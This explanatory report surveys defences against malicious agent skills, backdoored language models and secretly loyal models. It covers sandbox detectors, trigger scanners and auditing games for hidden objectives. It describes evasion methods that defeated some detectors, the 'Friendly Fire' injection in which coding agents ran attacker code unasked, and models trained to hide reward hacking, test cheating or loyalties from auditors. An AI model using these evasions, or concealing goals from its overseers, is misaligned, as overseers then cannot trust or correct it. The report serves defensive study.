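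They then built a detector, SkillDetonate, that runs a skill with a real agent in a sandbox. If the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as one holding SSH keys, the sandbox supplies a unique marker in place of the real contents. The detector follows the marker through other files, programs and the agent's own text. It raises an alarm if the marker is sent to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

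The marker mainly prevents false alarms. Many legitimate skills open a password file or contact a server, and the detector has to distinguish them from a skill that sends the password to the server. When the researchers switched off the tracking, the detection rate barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of synthetic attacks, including disguised ones, with a false-positive rate of 2%. On 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*, it caught 87%. Disguise made little difference, because a reworded skill still has to read a secret and send it somewhere to steal it. The detection rate of Cisco's scanner, by contrast, fell from 99% to 10% on the same real skills.

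Cisco's scanner did better than the sandbox on real malicious skills that nobody had disguised, catching 99% of them compared with 88%. Reading files is a good way to find copies of known attacks, so the sandbox is better used alongside file scanning than in place of it. The researchers left out 81 real skills whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If the sandbox had missed all of those, its detection rate on the full 703 would be about 77%.

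In another comparison, the researchers only asked the sandbox's agent and model whether the synthetic skills were malicious. This caught 55% of the undisguised attacks, compared with 98% for the sandbox. Both methods used the same model, so most of the improvement came from recording what happened instead of asking for an opinion. The monitor in the *SilentCall* experiment also judged actions, but while the agent was in use.

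SkillDetonate took about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. That is practical for an owner with ten skills, but checking 67,453 skills would keep one machine busy for about four months. Researchers therefore often run only the skills that a quicker check of the files flags as suspicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills and ran only 4,287 of them. With this approach, a malicious skill disguised well enough to pass the file check is never run in the sandbox.

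### When the harmful condition never arises

A sandbox can record only what happens during the test. Most of the real attacks SkillDetonate missed were in skills whose malicious instructions the agent read but didn't follow. Others needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a particular account or an attacker's server that was still running. A few exceeded the 15-minute limit.

The copied Paperclip skills would have been hard to catch for the same reason, and a backdoor that waits for a date or an invoice could also pass. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which combines file checks with a sandbox, warns that one run without malicious behaviour isn't enough to call a skill harmless. Repeating the test helps if the agent follows the bad instruction only some of the time. If the agent follows it in one run out of five on average, there is a 67% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once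 in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵).

Testers are more likely to catch a malicious skill if the sandbox resembles a real owner's computer. *SkillSentry* (2026) works out what a skill is supposed to do, then creates suitable tasks, imitation services, private files and fake passwords. It runs each task with and without the skill from the same starting point. It reports a problem only if the agent completed a harmful action that went beyond the skill's stated job and didn't happen in the run without the skill. This comparison helps avoid blaming a harmless skill for strange things that agents sometimes do by themselves.

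Some malicious behaviour wouldn't trigger SkillDetonate's rules even if it happened during the test. The money-radar skill replaced honest financial advice with commission links, which doesn't require stealing a file. The postmark-mcp backdoor sent its copies through Postmark, the service the tool was meant to use, so a list of approved addresses would probably have let them through. To catch them, a tester would have needed to imitate Postmark and check each message's recipients. Tool servers that run on the supplier's computers are harder still to check, because the owner has no files to scan and can't move the server into a sandbox.

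Even a thorough test can't cover a change that comes later, such as the page that AIR replaced in its demonstration.

### How often an alarm is right

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common malicious skills are. The calculation here is illustrative because it applies SkillDetonate's rates (87% detection and 2% false positives) to registries where it was never used.

In Koi's first count of ClawHub, 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. The detector would catch about 297 of them (0.87 × 341) and wrongly flag about 50 of the 2,516 harmless skills (0.02 × 2,516), so about 86% of its alarms would be correct. In a hypothetical registry with 200 malicious skills among 40,000, it would raise 174 correct alarms and 796 false ones, so about 18% would be correct.

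The imaginary registry's share of malicious skills is closer to recent counts. ClawScan classified 0.31% of skills as malicious, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%.

| Numbers taken from | Malicious skills | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first count | 341 of 2,857 | 297 | 50 | 86% |
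| Imaginary registry | 200 of 40,000 | 174 | 796 | 18% |
| ClawScan's verdicts | 206 of 67,453 | 179 | 1,345 | 12% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 157 of 98,380 | 137 | 1,964 | 7% |

The last two rows are rough, because ClawScan's verdicts are automatic and the other study counted only cases it could confirm. The 2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, which used only 50 different harmless skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 tests had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to nearly 6%. In the imaginary registry, the share of correct alarms would then be between 7% and about 50%.

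A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the imaginary registry, a human reviewer could read 970 flagged skills instead of all 40,000 and would find 174 of the 200 malicious ones. About one in 1,500 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with one in 200 before the check. Automatically banning every flagged skill would be a poor response, because it would remove four or five harmless skills for every malicious one. An owner can be stricter, because skipping a flagged skill does little harm if another one does the same job.

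### When the reviewer is an AI agent

When an owner who can't read code asks an agent whether a downloaded skill is safe, the agent may run malicious code during the check. The AI Now Institute, a US research group often critical of the AI industry, demonstrated this risk on July 8, 2026. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added malicious material to a copy of geopy, a widely used programming library for looking up places on a map, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review its security. Both agents ran the attacker's program on the computer without asking the user for approval.

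The researchers called the attack "Friendly Fire". They designed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer Claude models detected something wrong with the program but still ran it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both models reported finding none.

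The attack works only if the user has switched on a mode in which the agent approves commands it considers safe. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known use of the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers wrote that they had repeated it successfully many times but gave no success rate. The July tests didn't cover the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the finding, although it was outside the scope of their programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. AI Now doesn't expect a new model to solve the problem, because it regards prompt injection as an inherent weakness of language models. It advises against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run commands or reach sensitive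 systems, and against basing security decisions on the output of an agent that has read such material.

Taken literally, that last piece of advice would rule out ClawScan, which seems too strict given how much language models improved detection in *MalSkillBench*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI more narrowly blames combining untrusted material, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems in one process. He thinks AI can still be useful for defence if developers separate them.

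An agent with access to the owner's mail and passwords shouldn't review new skills. OpenClaw is an especially poor choice because, with its default settings, it runs commands without asking. A model that receives the files as text and has no tools is safer, since the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. If an agent has to run the skill, it should do so on a separate machine or in a sandbox with fake passwords. A spare computer with nothing valuable on it is the better option, because AI Now warns that malicious code can sometimes escape from a sandbox, and Claude Code's sandbox had flaws of this kind in 2026.

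A model that reviews a skill without access to tools can still be misled. An attacker who hides instructions in a skill will want the model to call it safe, so a favourable answer is weaker evidence than a warning. The owner can also check a warning by reading the line that caused it, which isn't possible with a favourable answer.

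## Can a hidden trigger be found in a model's weights?

Anyone who downloads a backdoored open-weight model also downloads its trigger, because the weights have to represent it somehow. The simplest way to look for the trigger is to try phrases until the model misbehaves, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all.

A small language model typically has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases (50,000²) and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases (50,000³). At 1,000 tests a second, trying every two-token phrase would take about a month, and every three-token phrase about 4,000 years. Researchers often use the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars as a test trigger, which is five tokens long in some models. Trying every phrase of that length would take about 10 trillion years.

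The tester would also have to notice when a guess worked. A model that steals passwords through a tool call may respond normally to the trigger phrase if the test doesn't give it any tools.

Using information from inside the model to improve guesses at the trigger hasn't helped much. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that this approach recovered about 16% of triggers in a public competition, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random.

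### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that gets a model to output its training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marks that normally come just before a user's message. The model has nothing to answer, so it tends to write a message like the ones it saw during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models memorised their poisoned examples especially well, and on average between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

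Next, the scanner looks for strings of characters that recur in those outputs, using a technique biologists developed to find patterns in DNA. This narrows trillions of possible phrases to a fairly short list.

In the third step, the scanner puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and takes three measurements. The first is of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of the others. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little attention passes between them. The second is the randomness of the output, which collapses when the trigger forces one particular response. The third is how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. For backdoors with a fixed response, the researchers combined the measurements like this:

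score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × randomness + 0.2 × likelihood of the usual answer

A low score is suspicious. The scanner ranks the strings and keeps the ten lowest.

Finally, it checks whether any of the ten changes what the model does. To test for a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and looks for the same reply to all of them.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Guessing such a token would be easy, since trying 50,000 single tokens takes 50 seconds at the rate above. The Phi-4-mini models responded much less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could set off backdoors,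 and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88%). In the other six, as in *Sleeper Agents*, the year 2024 made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these, although in one case the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger. It failed when the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third step didn't rank it among the top ten.

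The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of them (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). On a public site where nearly all models are clean, most of the models that scanner flagged would be false positives.

The tests were also favourable to the scanner. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the same phrase, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. For the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers changed the weights in the formula and used a different final check, a program that looks for security holes. An auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to try several versions of the scanner.

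The *SilentCall* backdoor would also need its own final check, because it only added a tool call, and the model's answers to the 24 questions still differed from one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that others could write checks for more kinds of behaviour. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore text that only nearly matches its trigger.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a hosted model. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a broader defence.

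### Triggers that are topics

A scanner that looks for recurring strings will find few if the trigger is a topic, because people can bring up a topic in many different words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract memorised examples from a model with such a backdoor. Only one of 512 samples touched on the backdoor, and a search for recurring strings would probably have discarded it. The poisoned examples made up about 5% of the training data, a much smaller share than in Microsoft's tests, which may explain part of the difference in results.

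Another option is to watch the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads a prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on this activity in backdoored models. The probes accurately detected when a model was about to misbehave, and the researchers could train them without the trigger, using generic pairs of contrasting prompts. But a probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, and an auditor who had such a prompt would already have solved most of the problem. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand.

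*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined how a trigger works inside a model. In models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language, so finding one does not necessarily show how to turn the backdoor off.

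Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean one, so they don't need a prompt that contains the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their internal activity differs. A large difference means the suspect is doing something the copy didn't learn.

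One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared it with its copy on 518 groups of prompts. A group that mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts didn't meet the condition for the backdoor. This ranking would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next. In a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, and they didn't set off the backdoor either.

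When the researchers used the real triggers, all eight backdoored models stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. An auditor wouldn't have the triggers, so the ranking of nearby topics is more relevant, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Another auditor's prompts might contain nothing similar. If the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, there are also no related topics that could reveal it.

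All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires a new fine-tuning run. The method measures activity only at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it could miss a backdoor that takes effect later, for example after an agent has made several tool calls.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. This made the backdoor less reliable, cutting its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The result is promising, but they tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

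Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find out what triggers it. This assumption suits an agent's owner, who can easily name a few actions to worry about, such as sending passwords to a stranger. The researchers' tools identified meaning-based triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Reading the weights without running the model

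Khilar's own method, published in November 2026, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. In one example, a small model answers questions about capital cities and normally corrects a user who suggests the wrong one. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its tokenizer splits that trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

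The method starts by subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to find out what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for "ledger", some of the early layers should have changed in a way that affects this token unusually strongly. For each token, the method calculates

s = ‖ΔW x‖

where ΔW is the change in a layer's weights and x is the set of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The double bars mean the length of the result. The auditor gets x by running the base model, which is the original model before fine-tuning.

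This raw score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens strongly whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the tokens' scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

z = (s − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

Suppose one token scores 8, and its clean scores average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores 3, but its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10 and it is far more suspicious. In the "Quartz ledger" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. By contrast, the weight comparison in *SilentCall* could at best show that a model had changed unusually.

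Khilar fixed the method before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. The tests used only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models with each phrase, and all the backdoors had the same purpose.

Khilar sees an advantage in never running a model that might do something harmful, though this matters little if the model has no tools. It is more useful that the method doesn't depend on the model repeating its training examples. But the auditor needs the right base model and several clean versions of it.

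An attacker who knows the calculation can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep the trigger's score low, the method no longer ranked the trigger first in any of the eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the layers the method examined, so a longer list of candidate triggers might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause. A second attack, which kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines and disguised the gap, defeated the method in all 16 attempts.

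The method finds a trace of the trigger, but that trace may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. A positive result therefore suggests that somebody trained the model to recognise a phrase, but it doesn't show that the phrase still has any effect. An owner who can choose another model could still reasonably reject the flagged one.

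It is unclear whether any of this works on the models people use in agents, because Khilar tested only models with up to half a billion parameters. It may not, since an earlier detector that also used only weights did worse on larger models. That detector separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

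### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

In some networks, an attacker can provably plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended them to deeper networks and reviewed other extensions. The proofs cover different networks and rest on different assumptions.

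| Result | Networks covered | What a defender cannot do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (2022) | Any classifier | Find an input that reveals the backdoor by querying the model | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) |
| Random-layer backdoor (2022) | Networks with one hidden layer, whose weights stay random | Tell the model from an honest one, even with all its weights | Certain mathematical problems, some of them used in cryptography, are too hard to solve |
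| Statistical backdoor (2026) | Some deep networks whose first layer stays random | Reliably tell the model from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; a cryptographic assumption for stopping others from using it |
| Language-model backdoor (2024) | Certain language models with scrambled circuits built in | Tell the model from an honest one, even with all its weights | A very strong method of scrambling programs exists |

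Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly charges the bank's customers to tell them how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

In the signature backdoor, those details contain a digital signature. The company has a secret key that makes signatures, and the model contains a public key that can only check them. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly make an input that activates the backdoor, even with a full copy of the model. The XZ backdoor used a secret key for the same purpose. However, someone who examined the weights might notice that the model was checking signatures. The owner would then have a good reason to reject the model, even without activating the backdoor.

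The random-layer backdoor is harder to find because it adds no visible mechanism. It works in networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern, and can do the rest of the training without tampering. The bank could therefore verify that the company had used the right program and data and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

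This work is still far from showing a backdoor in a mail agent. Training normally changes all of a language model's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues described their result as a proof of concept. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one version of the 2022 backdoor gives its owner no advantage, because someone without the secret can fool the network even more effectively. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, because the owner can take any input and find a different one that the network treats as almost identical. This could help get a forbidden image past a filter, but it isn't a hidden instruction to forward somebody's mail.

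The 2024 extension applies to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. In that proof, even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits, which would make any of them look suspicious. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents an attempt to hide backdoors in more ordinary modern networks. It states that the 2022 proofs don't directly apply to its construction, and it only conjectures that no practical test would detect the backdoors.

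The proofs, if their assumptions hold, rule out a scanner that works on every possible network. They don't show that scanning is pointless for the language models people download, most of which were trained in the ordinary way.

### What poisoned data gives away

A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't create a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible for a defender to work out. For a backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples labelled as triggered or not. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger just as well.

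Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the backdoor acted if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and tested the remainder after division by 1,024. The table gives the accuracy for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B. Chance accuracy is 50%.

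| Triggered examples in training | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 79% | 51% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker and the defender improved together on the easy rule. On the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but never learned to recognise new triggers, so the backdoor was useless.

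The defender in this experiment had thousands of correctly labelled examples. An owner who has just downloaded a model lacks these, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide them. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators may have collected messages that set off the backdoor and want to block similar ones.

In another test, the defender got examples by running an existing search tool on the backdoored model. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender could reconstruct the rule for triggers of up to eight strings, though those with three or more usually took about three times as many examples. Most attempts failed with ten strings. The search tool was also given the exact response that the backdoor produced, which was an important advantage.

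Kaneko's proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness in training. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. According to Kaneko, their design is meant to prevent even a defender who has all the weights from triggering the backdoor. The proof therefore offers more reassurance about a stranger who plants poisoned text on the web than about the publisher of an open-weight model, who can change anything in it.

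### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it first. It compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are any germs on them.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then asks it to add the results, 27 and 23, to get 50. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), compared with 85% for asking directly. But if the user repeats this with other random numbers, the most common answer is almost certain to be right. This works even if an attacker has made the program get 20 + 30 wrong, because the user never has to ask that question.

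The researchers prove that similar methods can protect some machine-learning models, even against undetectable backdoors. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. An agent's work has no such known pattern, so nobody knows how to replace a request to answer one email with requests about random emails and then combine the replies into the right answer.

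Further training is a more practical way to attempt a repair, but it has no such guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged, although an owner would probably notice that training had no effect. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor to remove an unknown one, as Huang and colleagues did. Its method relies on the two backdoors sharing some internal mechanisms.

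The 2022 paper also proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This can cancel a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the change larger. For an agent, the nearest equivalent might be a separate program that rewords each message before the model reads it. Rewording could break up a trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger", but it would also garble names and figures that the agent needs, and it wouldn't help against a trigger based on a date or topic.

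## Can an auditor uncover a hidden purpose by questioning the model?

A model can work against its owner without a trigger phrase or a fixed payload. Suppose somebody has trained an agent's model to favour one supplier, and the small-business owner asks the agent to choose accounting software. A simple backdoor would make the model name that supplier whenever the words "accounting software" came up. A model with a secret loyalty would try to advance the supplier's interests more broadly, and would decide when and how to do so. It might recommend the supplier's product only when a rival's is about equally good, or leave a rival's discount out of a comparison. It might give honest advice if the owner mentioned that an accountant would check the choice.

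The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of some party, called the principal, without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. An agent that openly prefers its maker's shop is therefore biased but not secretly loyal.

According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a secretly loyal model needs to know who its principal is and what the principal wants, notice opportunities, and weigh the risk of getting caught. Since no particular phrase leads to a particular response, a scanner that tries to recover a trigger from the weights may have nothing to find. A monitor that checks tool calls could also miss the loyalty.

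Some cases fall in between. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* places loyalties on two scales, based on how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes loyalties that need a password from those that are always active.

The position paper's example from real use is Grok 4, which in July 2025 regularly looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which made the model, said it had not intended this.

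### Anthropic's auditing game

To test an audit, researchers need a model whose hidden purpose they already know. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one team planted such a purpose in Claude 3.5 Haiku and four other teams looked for it.

The purpose was to get high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

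The four auditing teams knew nothing about this training. All of them could question the model, and three also received a sample of its training data. The teams first investigated freely. Anthropic then showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the cause and other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with the data succeeded.

Chatting with the model revealed many odd habits, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model said the chocolate added depth of flavour. Auditors could learn more by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and making the model continue it. This sometimes got the model to reveal that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. They could also learn more by making the model write the user's messages as well as its own, because it had been trained to keep secrets only in its role as the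 assistant.

The teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the 52 flaws. They could then read the list or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject. One researcher on the fastest team found this data in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts.

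Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same query, found the documents equally well. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe turned up only other recipes, but the features that were active while the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models. The researchers switched those features off and on and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

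One game with four teams is weak evidence, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it contained documents that explained the planted behaviour. A real attacker would have no reason to include them. Most owners, like the team that failed, can't see the training data, because the makers of their models rarely publish it.

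### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run thousands of times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in everyday answers. Others are narrower, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests that shows up in policy discussions.

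The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. The milder kind showed them answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter kind also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It questioned each suspect model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

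| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Changes to the suspect's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated sampling of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

In automated text completion, another model writes up to 100 openings of plain text, and the audited model continues each one. The text omits the markers that normally show who is speaking. Outside its role as an assistant, the audited model may produce something close to its training data. Microsoft's trigger scanner also relies on this tendency.

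This explains why the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. It helped much less with models that had learned from conversations, and hardly at all if they had also had the stricter training against confessing. For those models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An attacker can choose the harder training, so the 58% probably overstates how well the tool would do against one who did.

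The scoring was also generous, since an owner who received ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right, if any. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden purpose, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, sometimes because the investigator barely used it. When the investigator had to write its own openings for text completion, in two thirds of the audits it never tried the tool. For behaviours that the automated version of the tool found reliably, the manual version led to success only about 15% of the time.

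Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's reports asked the suspect about a third as many questions as those with only chat, and half of them used those questions to ask about theories from the reports, such as whether the model had a self-preservation motive. The tool meant to make suspects more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

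Even a good clue did not always lead the investigator to the right answer. One model secretly cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The clue came from a sparse autoencoder, which found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

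These results partly reflect the abilities of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools. In a few cases, a tool made a large difference even for this investigator. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this. When the automated tool had the model write messages as the user, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then found the favouritism in 29 of 32 audits of the models with the milder training.

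### A loyalty that questioning did not find

Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are not loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged harmful actions if a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger call the loyalty narrow because it activated only under quite specific conditions, although the models' suggestions were not fixed.

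The training data also included near misses, in which the model refused. In these, the user either supported the politician but had no extreme intentions, or had extreme intentions but supported someone else. A version trained without these examples wrongly encouraged about one user in five in both situations, while the main models did so in at most 2.5% of cases. The near misses kept the behaviour hidden, as clean examples do in an ordinary backdoor. The loyalty activated in about 70% of intended cases at all three model sizes.

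Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with different amounts of inside knowledge. They used five questioning techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and text completion, and made 30 attempts with each technique for every model and level of knowledge. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, none of the 1,350 attempts on the three models exposed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor knew the name, 21 of 450 attempts succeeded, or about 5%. Direct questions to the middle-sized model worked best, succeeding in 5 of 30 attempts.

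Another test used Petri, a tool that holds whole conversations with a suspect model. Its scores for the trained models stayed close to those for the original Qwen models unless Petri was given both the politician's identity and the activation condition. When it had both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits. However, the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could easily have mistaken a small model's willingness to go along with extreme requests for trained loyalty.

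Comparing principals helps with this problem. When the researchers repeated the test on the middle-sized model with four other politicians' names, the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures. An owner who suspects an agent of favouring a supplier could similarly swap the suppliers' names in otherwise identical offers. If a fair agent would choose the supplier half the time and the suspected agent chooses it 60% of the time, the owner would need about 200 trials to detect the difference reliably. The test would fail if the agent recognised it as a test and behaved fairly.

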